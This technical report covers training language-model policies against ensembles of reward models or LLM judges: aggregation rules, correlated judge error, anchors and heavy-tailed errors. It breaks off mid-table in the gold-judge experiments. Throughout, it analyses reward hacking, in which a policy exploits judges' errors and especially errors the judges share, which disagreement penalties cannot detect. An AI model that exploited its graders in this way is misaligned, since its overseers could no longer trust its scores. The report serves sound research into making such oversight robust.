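# Training a policy against an ensemble of AI judges or reward models

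## How a policy is trained against several judges

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to continue text from a very large collection of documents. In the second stage, developers train it to give responses that people prefer, or that are correct or safe, which requires a score for every response the model tries. People cannot grade that many responses, so an automatic grader supplies most of the scores. Researchers call the model in training the *policy*. The grader may be a *reward model*, a network trained on preference data to give each response a numerical score, or an *LLM judge*, a language model prompted or trained to grade another model's output. This report uses "judge" for both where the difference does not matter.

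Judges make mistakes, and training rewards a high score whether or not the response deserves it. The policy therefore drifts towards whatever scores well, including responses that exploit the judge's errors, which is called *reward hacking*. One common remedy is an *ensemble*, in which several judges score each response and a formula, the *aggregation rule*, combines their scores into a single reward. Researchers hope that a response that exploits one judge's errors will not score well with the rest. Averaging reduces the errors peculiar to one judge but not the errors they all share, and much of the research on ensembles is aimed at measuring how much of each kind there is.

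### Where a score comes from

A reward model starts from preference pairs. A person sees a prompt $x$ and two responses, and marks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952, assumes that each response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that only the gap between the two scores matters:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

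Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Fitting the model means adjusting $r$ to make people's recorded preferences as probable as possible. This is equivalent to maximizing the average of $\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$ over the data, where $y^+$ is the preferred response and $y^-$ the other. To build $r$, developers often take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that returns a single number, and train the whole network on the pairs (see the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026).

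An LLM judge needs no preference data of its own, but someone still has to decide how to get a number out of it. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set three ways side by side. In each, the judge receives a prompt, a response and one criterion that the response may or may not meet. The simplest way is to let the judge write a verdict and read the text. The second skips the writing and compares the probabilities that the judge assigns to the two possible answers,

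$$\Delta = \log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No}),$$

which $\sigma$ then turns into a score between 0 and 1. For the third, the experimenters leave the judge's weights alone and train a small linear classifier on its internal activations. A weighted sum over all the criteria gives the reward. The choice matters a good deal. With the same 1.7-billion-parameter model underneath, agreement with reference labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o on a set of science questions was 0.443 for the first method, 0.449 for the second and 0.835 for the third (macro-F1, where 1 is perfect).

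Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, ask the judge "Is the answer correct?" and use the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward, without a list of criteria.

Other judges compare two responses instead of grading one, and their verdicts can depend on the order in which the responses appear. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), two judges with 26 and 31 billion parameters compared each pair in both orders. On 294 reference pairs, the smaller judge chose the same position both times in 15% of cases and the larger judge in 17%, so order determined the verdict on those pairs. On average, both judges favored the first response, the larger one more strongly. This bias is easy to correct because it is well known, but it is also a small example of two judges being wrong in the same direction.

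### What training does with the score

The simplest use of a score involves no training at all. In *best-of-n*, the policy writes $n$ responses to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. A larger $n$ means harder optimization. The usual yardstick for how far this moves the output from the original policy is the *KL divergence*, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and for best-of-n it is at most

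$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The distance grows slowly, from about 1.8 for $n = 16$ to 8.4 for $n = 12{,}500$, while the number of chances to find one of the judge's errors grows in proportion to $n$.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes responses, the judge scores them, and an update raises the probability of the high-scoring ones; then the cycle repeats, often for thousands of steps. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm in most of the early work, limits how much each update may change. Group-relative methods draw several responses to one prompt and credit each with the amount by which its score exceeds the group's mean. Most set-ups for training on learned rewards also charge the policy for moving away from its starting point $\pi_0$:

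$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The second term is the *KL penalty*, and $\beta$ sets its strength. This problem has an exact solution, which Liu and colleagues also give:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The exponential magnifies small errors in the judge's scores. With $\beta = 0.1$, if the judge overrates one response by 0.6 points and scores the rest correctly, the optimal policy's odds of giving that response over any other are $e^6$, or about 400, times too high. Real training runs move towards this optimum but stop well short of it. The penalty limits the damage by keeping the policy near responses that it would have given anyway. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the penalty does not correct the judge. It also holds back real improvements along with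 false ones.

If optimization goes on long enough, the score may keep rising while true quality falls, a stage called *overoptimization*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurement of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model (a *gold judge*) in place of human opinion, and trained smaller reward models on its preferences to supply the reward. The gold score rose, peaked and then fell. For best-of-n, it followed the curve $d(a - bd)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. In their reinforcement-learning runs, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

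Later work has asked how the safe distance depends on data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and found that the achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of preference comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence that the policy may spend. Once $K$ passes $\log M$, moving further gains nothing and risks a loss. The logarithm makes this expensive: to double the useful distance one has to square the number of comparisons. Their theoretical upper bound also holds however one turns the comparisons into a reward. Within their stylized model, then, five reward models fitted to the same comparisons cannot beat the ceiling that applies to one. They may get closer to it, and judges that bring knowledge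 from elsewhere, such as different pretraining, fall outside the model.

### Combining the scores

Let $r_1, \dots, r_k$ be the scores that $k$ judges give to one response. Five aggregation rules cover most of the experiments:

- The **mean**, $\bar r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i$.
- The **median**, the middle score once they are in order.
- The **minimum**, $\min_i r_i$.
- The **mean minus standard deviation**, $\bar r - s$, where $s^2 = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2$ is the variance of the scores.
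- The **mean minus a variance penalty**, $\bar r - \lambda s^2$, where the experimenter chooses $\lambda$.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) explain the reasoning behind three of them in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. The mean offers little protection against a single faulty judge, because one judge that overrates a response by enough raises the average. The minimum overrates a response only if every judge does, but a single judge that wrongly gives a good response a low score can veto it. The variance penalty is a compromise. It treats *disagreement*, the spread of the judges' scores, as a sign that at least one score is wrong, and lowers the response's combined score. They used $\lambda = 0.5$ for best-of-n. That value may not suit an ensemble that scores on a different scale, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

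With LLM judges the members' scores are often log-probabilities, and there the mean behaves differently. Rentschler and Roberts allow for several judges and several questions through a weighted sum,

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{j,k} v_j\, w_k \log p_{j,k}.$$

Here judge $j$ gives the desired answer to question $k$ with probability $p_{j,k}$, and an expert fixes the weights $v_j$ and $w_k$ beforehand. Averaging logarithms is the same as taking a geometric mean of the probabilities. If three judges put the chance of "Yes" at 0.9 and a fourth at 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.68 and the geometric mean 0.29. A sceptical judge therefore pulls the reward down hard, while an over-generous one can add little, because no probability exceeds 1.

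### The zero point

All of these rules depend on a score of 1 from one judge meaning about the same as a score of 1 from another. There is no reason to expect this of reward models fitted to preference pairs, because the Bradley–Terry formula contains only the gap between two scores. Adding 10 to every score that a reward model gives on some prompt changes none of the preferences it predicts. In general, $r(x,y)$ and $r(x,y) + C(x)$ fit the training data equally well, whatever constant $C(x)$ one picks for each prompt.

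With a single reward model, the constant $C(x)$ is harmless because best-of-n compares responses to the same prompt, so the constant cancels. With several reward models, each may have its own $C(x)$, and then, as Eisenstein and colleagues note, the minimum or median of their scores isn't meaningful. Suppose one reward model scores responses P and Q at 2 and 1, and a second scores them at 0 and 3. The minimum is 0 for P and 1 for Q, so Q wins. Now add 10 to both of the second model's scores, which doesn't change its preference between the responses. The minimum becomes 2 for P and 1 for Q, so P wins. The second model's scores are now never the lowest, so the minimum depends only on the first model. The variance penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$ also switches from Q to P. Only the mean is unaffected, with Q ahead by 1 in both cases.

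Eisenstein and colleagues settle the matter with a small extra term in the training objective. In a form to maximize, it reads

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))\big] - \eta\, \mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-))^2\big],$$

with $\eta$ a small positive number. The new term vanishes when the two scores in a pair add up to zero, and for any one pair a shift in $C(x)$ can bring that about without touching the gap between them. Since the first term is completely flat in $C(x)$, even a tiny $\eta$ is enough to pin the constant down. Members trained on the same pairs then share a zero: the midpoint of the pair.

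Reward models trained on grades for single responses do not have this problem, because the grades fix the level of the scores. LLM judges that return a probability also have a fixed scale, though one may still be stricter than another. The general remedy is to subtract each judge's average score and divide by a scale factor, both estimated on separate data. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use this correction and note that one average per judge does not remove an offset that the judge has only on certain prompts. The remaining offsets can be mistaken for disagreement about the response.

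### Five judges and three responses

Suppose five judges use the same zero and scale, and the policy has produced three responses to one prompt. Response A is good, and the judges give it 1.0, 0.9, 1.1, 1.0 and 1.0. Response B is bad but exploits an error in the first judge, so it gets 6.0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. Response C is also bad but exploits an error that all five judges share, so it gets 1.6, 1.5, 1.7, 1.6 and 1.6.

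| Rule | A (good) | B (fools one judge) | C (fools all five) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.60 |
| Median | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.60 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.50 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.94 | −0.90 | 1.54 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 1.00 | −1.25 | 1.60 |

The mean ranks B above A because of one absurd score, while the other four rules rank A first by a wide margin. The variance penalty hardly needs tuning here, since any $\lambda$ above about 0.08 puts A first.

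All five rules fail against C. Every judge scores C 0.6 higher than A, so the spread is the same and no value of $\lambda$ can rank A above C. A cleverer formula would not help much either, since any rule that rises when every judge's score rises must rank C above A. A conservative rule would be enough protection if the policy never produced responses like C. Such responses may be very rare in the policy's ordinary output, but because training searches for high scores, they may still turn up there.

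## Theory of which errors an ensemble removes

Every aggregation rule in the last example failed on response C because all five judges overrated it by the same amount. How much a policy can gain from responses like C depends on how strongly the judges' errors are correlated. Afrin and Shihab derive this relationship for best-of-n selection, and most of their argument uses only the algebra of variances.

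### A score in three parts

Fix one prompt and let the policy write responses to it. Once all judges use a common scale, judge $j$ gives response $y$ the score

$$r_j(y) = q(y) + b_j + e_j(y).$$

Here $q$ is true quality. The offset $b_j$ is the average amount by which the judge over- or underrates the policy's responses to this prompt. The error $e_j$ is whatever remains, so it averages zero over those responses.

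Like the constant $C(x)$ in the previous section, an offset cannot change which response wins, but an error can. Suppose every judge overrates long answers. If all the responses to a prompt are equally long, the bias is part of the offsets and doesn't affect the selection. If their lengths vary, the bias is part of the errors, and the policy can gain reward by writing longer answers.

### What averaging removes

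Let each of $k$ judges have error variance $\sigma^2$ (a number, unrelated to the logistic function $\sigma(z)$ above), and let $\rho$ be the average correlation between two judges' errors. The variance of the mean error $\bar e$ is a sum of $k$ variances and $k(k-1)$ covariances, divided by $k^2$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2}{k^2} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\rho\right).$$

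With $\rho = 0$ this is $\sigma^2/k$, the familiar gain from averaging. With $\rho = 1$ there is no gain at all. For the cases in between, it helps to write each error as $e_j = c + u_j$, where $c$ is the shared error and $u_j$ the member-specific error, all of them independent. Their variances are $\rho\sigma^2$ and $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$, and the formula becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{k}.$$

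Only the second term shrinks as $k$ grows. For five judges with $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the two terms are 0.5 and 0.1, so 83% of the variance of the mean error is shared, and adding more judges of the same kind can reduce only the other 17%.

The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges that would have the same error variance:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

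If the errors of $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, the ensemble is worth $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent judges, which can never exceed $1/\rho$. With $\rho = 0.5$, five judges are worth 1.67 and a thousand are worth just under 2. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten LLM judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, which makes the ten worth about 3.5. Twenty judges with the same correlation would be worth 4.0.

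Disagreement behaves quite differently. Write $D(y)$ for the variance of the scores on response $y$, which was $s^2$ in the aggregation rules. True quality cancels out of $D$, since it adds the same amount to each score and to the mean. Shared error cancels for the same reason. An old identity, which *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!* (2025) applies to panels of LLM judges, makes plain what is left:

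$$(\bar r - q)^2 = \frac{1}{k}\sum_j (r_j - q)^2 - D.$$

Disagreement is therefore the amount by which averaging improves on a typical member for that response. It is not a measure of how far the average is from the truth. If the judges have equal offsets, the expected disagreement is

$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \sigma^2 - \mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \sigma^2(1-\rho)\frac{k-1}{k}.$$

Unequal offsets between judges also add to their disagreement. Five independent judges with $\sigma^2=1$ have an expected disagreement of 0.8, while five identical judges have none. So when individual accuracy is equal, the ensemble whose judges disagree more is better.

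### Why the judges' scores cannot reveal shared error

One might hope to estimate the shared error by collecting enough scores and analyzing them cleverly. Afrin and Shihab prove that this is impossible without further assumptions, and the proof takes one line. Choose any property $h(y)$ that averages zero over the responses, such as length relative to the average length. Now imagine a second world in which true quality is $q + h$ and each judge's error is $e_j - h$. The scores in the two worlds are identical:

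$$(q + h) + b_j + (e_j - h) = q + b_j + e_j.$$

An ensemble's scores can be the same whether its judges favor long answers because those answers are better or because the judges share a bias. One therefore can't tell the two cases apart from the mean, the disagreement, the correlations or anything else calculated from the scores. Adding judges or responses doesn't help, since $h$ can be extended to cover them.

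One way around the proof is to assume something about the judges, for instance that most are competent. *CoEval* (2026), a system for ranking language models without labeled data, gives more weight to judges that agree with the consensus. It withstood three deliberately broken judges in a panel with four good ones. When the panel instead combined the four good judges with five that shared the same systematic error, the five formed the consensus, received all the weight and reversed the ranking.

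*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) reports more hopefully that its risk measure, SCUR, separated wrong verdicts from right ones even on items where at least 80% of the judges' votes agreed. This does not contradict the proof. Judges may behave differently when they are wrong, and a measure can detect that, but the experimenters needed known answers to check whether SCUR did. The result also doesn't establish whether SCUR would keep working against a policy trained on the judges' scores.

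### What an external anchor can repair

The other way around the proof is to use an *external anchor*, a source of truth outside the ensemble, such as a known answer, a program check or a human label. Subtracting the anchor's value from a judge's score gives an estimate of the judge's error. Many anchors are noisy, and their noise carries over into this estimate.

Suppose the anchor's score is $q + \eta$, where $\eta$ is independent noise with variance $\tau^2$. The estimated error of judge $j$ is then $e_j - \eta$. Because $\eta$ is the same for every judge, it looks like shared error. It adds $\tau^2$ to every estimated variance and covariance but does not change the disagreement between judges. For example, take five judges with independent errors, $\sigma^2 = 1$, and an anchor with $\tau^2 = 1$. Each judge's error appears to have variance 2, and each pair of errors appears to have covariance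 1 and correlation 0.5. The effective number of judges therefore appears to be 1.67, although it is actually 5. Any experiment that treats one stronger model's scores as the truth may overstate shared error in this way.

A second anchor with its own independent noise removes the problem. One estimates the mean error twice, once against each anchor, and takes the covariance between the two estimates:

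$$\mathrm{Cov}(\bar e - \eta_1,\; \bar e - \eta_2) = \mathrm{Var}(\bar e).$$

In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab with a true variance of 0.625 and $\tau^2 = 1$, the estimated variance was 1.626 with one anchor and 0.623 with two.

The repair works only if the anchors' errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. Otherwise, it can underestimate the judges' shared error, which is more dangerous than overestimating it. If each of two anchors carries half of the judges' shared error, the calculation finds only a quarter of the shared variance, because $(1-\tfrac12)(1-\tfrac12) = \tfrac14$. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend anchors that work by different mechanisms, such as an exact check and a held-out judge. They found that the rank correlation between two held-out reward models from different families was 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.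 At least one of these models must be a poor anchor for the open-ended prompts.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation*, tries to measure such contamination instead of assuming it away. The model has a single shared error, which enters every judge in full and each anchor to an unknown degree. Let $A$ be the covariance between two judges, $B$ the covariance between two anchors, and $M_1$ and $M_2$ the covariances of each anchor with the judges' mean. The variance of true quality is then

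$$\frac{AB - M_1M_2}{A + B - M_1 - M_2},$$

provided the denominator is not zero, and the variance of the shared error is $A$ minus this. But if some bias affects judges and anchors equally, the formula counts it as quality, so the identification problem returns one level further out. The formula also has no valid application to real data yet. Both real panels that Sunkavalli tried, one of human raters and one of language models from six providers, failed a preliminary test of whether the model fits.

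Data requirements are a further obstacle. Afrin and Shihab used two anchors to certify a bound on real mathematics problems, with 80 pairs of responses. The estimated error variance had a median of 0.017, but the allowance for estimating it from so few pairs was about 0.61, so all 855 certificates were valid but too loose to be useful. They calculate that a useful certificate would need around 100,000 pairs.

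### How much a search can gain from the remaining error

Variance describes a typical response, but best-of-$n$ picks an untypical one, so the relevant quantity is the *overstatement*, the amount by which the selected response's mean score exceeds its true quality. Excluding the average offset, which search cannot affect, the overstatement is at most the largest mean error among the $n$ candidates.

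To bound it, assume that the errors are sub-Gaussian, meaning that large errors are no more common than under a Gaussian distribution with variance $v$. For Gaussian errors $v$ is just $\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)$. For any $t > 0$, the exponential of the largest error is no greater than the sum of the exponentials of all of them, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_i \bar e_i\Big] \le \frac{1}{t}\log\Big(n\,e^{t^2v/2}\Big) = \frac{\log n}{t} + \frac{tv}{2}.$$

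The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2\log n / v}$, where it equals

$$\sqrt{2v\log n}.$$

The candidates need not be independent of one another. By a similar argument, the selected response's quality is on average at most twice this amount below the best candidate's.

For $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $n = 32$, the formulas give these values:

| Ensemble | Variance of the mean error | Expected disagreement | Effective number of judges | Bound on overstatement |
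|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.63 |
| Five, $\rho = 0$ | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.00 | 1.18 |
| Five, $\rho = 0.25$ | 0.40 | 0.60 | 2.50 | 1.67 |
| Five, $\rho = 0.5$ | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.67 | 2.04 |
| Five, $\rho = 0.9$ | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.09 | 2.53 |
| Unlimited, $\rho = 0.5$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.86 |

With $\rho = 0.5$, no number of judges brings the bound below 1.86 at $n = 32$. Since $v = \sigma^2/k_{\text{eff}}$, searching $n^{k_{\text{eff}}}$ responses with an ensemble gives the same bound as searching $n$ responses with a single judge. Five independent judges reach the single judge's bound of 2.63 at $32^5$, or about 34 million responses. Five judges with $\rho = 0.5$ reach it at about 320, and an unlimited number with the same correlation reach it at 1,024.

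The bound is tight only for the largest of the candidates' mean errors, which approaches $\sqrt{2v\log n}$ as $n$ grows if the errors are independent and Gaussian. At $n = 32$, the largest of 32 standard Gaussian errors averages about 2.07, compared with a bound of about 2.63. The selected response usually has a smaller error than the largest, because its quality also helped it to be selected. Across 120 simulated combinations of ensemble size, correlation and $n$, Afrin and Shihab found that the largest error reached at most 79% of its bound, the overstatement at most 56% and the loss of quality at most 12%.

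A response can get a misleading score and still be good. Suppose quality has variance 1 and is independent of the errors, and five judges with $\rho = 0.5$ choose among 32 responses. By the Gaussian formulas, the winner's mean error averages 0.98, but its quality averages 1.64 above the policy's average. Both figures rise with $n$, so overoptimization never occurs in this model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove more generally that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. They conclude that the decline Gao and colleagues measured probably comes from a dependence between error and quality, which the simple model leaves out.

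### Why disagreement gives no warning in the Gaussian case

If a search selects overrated responses, perhaps the judges will at least disagree about them. In the equal-variance Gaussian case they will not. This is a deduction from the model and not an experimental finding, and it needs one more assumption, that every pair of judges has the same correlation. The covariance of the mean error with any one judge's error is

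$$\mathrm{Cov}(\bar e, e_j) = \frac{\sigma^2 + (k-1)\rho\sigma^2}{k} = \mathrm{Var}(\bar e),$$

and therefore $\mathrm{Cov}(\bar e,\, e_j - \bar e) = 0$. For jointly Gaussian variables, zero covariance means independence. Disagreement depends only on the deviations $e_j - \bar e$, so it is independent of the mean error. It is also independent of the mean score, as long as quality has nothing to do with the member-specific errors.

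Selecting on the mean score then does not affect how much the judges disagree. For five judges with $\rho = 0.5$, the expected disagreement is 0.4 on a random response and the same on the highest-scoring of 32 responses or of a million, even though the winner of 32 is overrated by 0.98 on average.

A disagreement penalty does not help against shared error either. As with response C, a trick that adds 1 to the shared error leaves the disagreement $D$ unchanged and raises the mean, the minimum and $\bar r - \lambda D$ by 1 each, so the policy gains as much from exploiting shared error as before.

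In this setting, the conservative rules do slight harm because they add noise to the selection. The minimum of five judges with $\rho = 0.5$ has an error variance of about 0.72, compared with 0.60 for the mean. Penalties can therefore help only when the model's assumptions don't hold.

### When one judge fails badly

Such departures may well be common. Suppose all $k$ judges agree about a response until the policy finds a change that raises one judge's score by $a$. The mean rises by $a/k$, and disagreement rises from zero to $a^2(k-1)/k^2$. Under the mean, a larger $a$ always pays. Under the variance penalty the profit is

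$$\frac{a}{k} - \lambda\,\frac{a^2(k-1)}{k^2},$$

which is never more than $1/(4\lambda(k-1))$. With five judges and $\lambda = 0.5$, fooling one judge gains at most 0.125, and it loses reward as soon as $a$ exceeds 2.5. The minimum doesn't pay for it at all.

How often this matters depends on the tails of the error distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail falls more slowly than any exponential, so extreme values are fairly common. When a sum of independent Gaussian errors is large, all of them tend to be moderately large. A large sum of independent heavy-tailed errors usually comes from one enormous error, a fact that Kwa and colleagues take from the statistical literature. If member-specific errors are heavy-tailed, a very high mean score is therefore likely to come from a single failed judge. Disagreement will then be high too, so the mean and the disagreement are no longer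 independent.

Averaging is weak protection against heavy-tailed errors. Suppose the chance that a judge's error exceeds $t$ falls as $t^{-3}$, and one judge's error exceeds some high level on one response in a thousand. The mean error of five independent judges exceeds that level on about one response in 25,000. If the ensemble uses the minimum score instead, all five errors must exceed the level at once, which happens on one response in $10^{15}$.

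More search also increases the largest error by more when tails are heavy. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes tails by a parameter $\theta$, where the chance of exceeding $t$ falls roughly as $\exp(-t^\theta)$. The largest of $n$ errors then grows as $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$. Going from 32 to 1,024 responses multiplies the largest error by 1.4 for Gaussian tails ($\theta = 2$), by 2 for exponential tails ($\theta = 1$) and by 4 for $\theta = 0.5$.

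Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of true quality and has a heavy tail, sufficiently heavier than that of quality, then responses with extremely high scores are on average no better than the policy's ordinary output. A KL penalty does not prevent this, because giving an extremely overrated response with a tiny probability can raise the average score a great deal while barely changing the KL divergence. Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, a related measure that imposes a larger penalty when rare responses become much more likely.

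It is unclear whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, and a direct search for high-scoring token sequences found nothing extreme. However, the search did not cover all possible sequences, and the models are small by current standards. The effect of tails also depends on how error relates to quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives an example in which the two are linked and a lighter tail makes quality fall faster.

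### When some responses are harder to judge

Errors can also cause trouble without heavy tails if they are larger on some responses than on others. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats the case of right and wrong answers with Gaussian scores. Right answers have the higher average, $\mu_c > \mu_w$, but wrong answers have the wider spread, $\sigma_w > \sigma_c$. A little search helps, because right answers score higher on average. A lot of search hurts, because the very highest scores belong to wrong answers. The turning point is at roughly

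$$n^* = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

If the averages differ by 1 and the spreads are 1 and 1.5, this is about 7 responses.

Combining this formula with the ensemble variance shows how using several judges would move the turning point. Assume that all the spread within each group is judge error, with the same correlation in both groups. Averaging then divides both variances by $k_{\text{eff}}$, which moves the turning point from $n^*$ to $(n^*)^{k_{\text{eff}}}$. Five independent judges move it from 7 to about 22,000. An ensemble with substantial shared error delays overoptimization much less. At $\rho = 0.5$, five judges move the turning point to 28, and no number of judges moves it beyond 55.

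A disagreement penalty helps in this case because judges whose errors are larger on wrong answers also disagree more about those answers. In the example with five judges and $\rho = 0.5$, expected disagreement is 0.4 on right answers and 0.9 on wrong ones, so a penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$ lowers the scores of wrong answers by 0.25 more on average. The penalty still does not detect shared error. It works because shared and member-specific errors are large on the same responses, and it would stop working if the policy found responses on which the errors are large and purely shared.

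The independence result fails in a similar way when judges are unequally noisy. If one judge is much noisier than the rest, a high mean score usually comes partly from that judge, whose score will stand out from the others. The best fixed correction is to give noisier judges less weight. If the error covariances are known, the weights that minimize the error variance are proportional to the row sums of the inverse covariance matrix. In Afrin and Shihab's one real-model test, no such refinement selected reliably better responses than the plain mean.

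### Choosing the strength of a penalty

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from one formula. They treat the reward of a response as uncertain, with the judges' scores as samples from its distribution. An imaginary adversary may shift this distribution downwards but pays a price $\beta$ per unit of KL divergence for doing so. The worst case is

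$$\tilde r = -\beta\log\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_j e^{-r_j/\beta}\right).$$

A very large $\beta$ makes the adversary powerless, so the formula gives the mean, while a $\beta$ near zero gives the minimum. If the scores are Gaussian, the formula reduces to the mean minus $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, where $\sigma^2$ is now the variance of the uncertain reward. This is the variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$.

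In the previous section's example, the penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$ gave response B, which fooled one judge, a score of −1.25. That is lower than any judge's score, so it is hard to justify as a worst case. The exact formula with $\beta = 1$ gives B a score of 0.47. Response A stays at 1.00, so it still beats B. Response C, which fooled all five judges, gets 1.60 and beats both, as it did under the other rules.

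Hahami and colleagues stress that the formula is only as good as the distribution it is given, and an ensemble may supply a poor one. With five members, the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026), a theoretical study of ensembles, raises a deeper objection. If the members are networks trained once on the same data, and the data do not settle what they should predict, their spread reflects their random initialization, and the training settings determine its scale. That spread can be far larger or far smaller than the real uncertainty. Reward models that differ only in their random seed come close to this case, so a penalty tuned on one such ensemble may be badly wrong for another.

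The proofs that favor pessimism also require some independence among ensemble members. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the minimum over an ensemble and treats each member as an independent estimate of the true reward, an assumption that fails when members share errors. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which describes a ranking system that subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean, warns that bias common to all its reward models remains uncorrected.

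### A policy that keeps adapting

The results so far concern a fixed policy whose responses the judges rank. Afrin and Shihab extend their bound to a search that reacts to earlier scores. Each new response may depend on all the previous ones, as long as the mean error is still sub-Gaussian and centered on zero given this history.

Training is likely to break that condition. An update makes high-scoring responses more common, including the overrated ones, so under the new policy the mean error is already above zero. The Gaussian model gives an idea of the size. If quality has variance 1, the policy that earns the highest mean score for a KL divergence of $d$ has an average error of

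$$v\sqrt{\frac{2d}{1+v}}.$$

For five judges with $\rho = 0.5$, this is 2.1 at $d = 10$ and 4.7 at $d = 50$, with no change in expected disagreement. These figures come from the model, not from a training run, and even they assume that the error variances and correlations stay as they were at the start. That assumption may not hold if the policy moves towards responses on which nobody has calibrated the judges. Afrin and Shihab acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover a policy that keeps adapting to its judges.

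## Experiments in which a larger model stands in for the truth

To find out how an ensemble holds up as a policy adapts to it, researchers have to train the policy and measure its true quality along the way. Paying people to grade responses at every stage costs too much, so most early experiments used the gold-judge design of Gao and colleagues. Coste and colleagues applied this design to ensembles in October 2023 and made the strongest early case for using them, but their evidence is dated and comes from models that are tiny by current standards.

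### Five reward models that differ only in their seeds

The gold judge was a 7-billion-parameter reward model for human preferences from *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback. After some training on demonstrations, the 1.4-billion-parameter policy wrote two responses to each instruction, and the gold judge marked the better one. Gao and colleagues had left all of their gold judge's labels unchanged. Coste and colleagues also made a second version of the data with 25% of the labels wrong, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

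Each ensemble had five reward models of the same size, which was 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. All five started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same labels with the same settings. They differed only in the random seed, which determined the initial values of the output layer and the order of the training pairs.

The experimenters then optimized the policy in two ways. Best-of-$n$ used $n$ up to 12,500 and took about 700 GPU hours, and PPO ran for 3,000 steps (6,000 for the largest reward models). They compared the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty with a single reward model. For the single-model baseline, they optimized the policy against each of the five members separately and averaged the results.

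### Best-of-n

With 44-million-parameter reward models, neither the minimum nor the variance penalty showed any overoptimization up to $n = 12{,}500$. The mean performed as well with clean labels but overoptimized with noisy ones. At the end of the search, the ensembles' gold scores were about 30% above the single-model average with clean labels and about 75% above it with noisy labels.

Those percentages sound more impressive than they are, because they depend on the arbitrary zero of the gold judge's score. Coste and colleagues also report win rates, the share of comparisons in which the gold judge gives the ensemble's response a higher score than a single reward model's response. A rate of 50% means no difference. With 25% wrong labels, the win rates were:

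| Reward models | Optimization | Mean | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | Best-of-12,500 | 57.7% | 61.3% |
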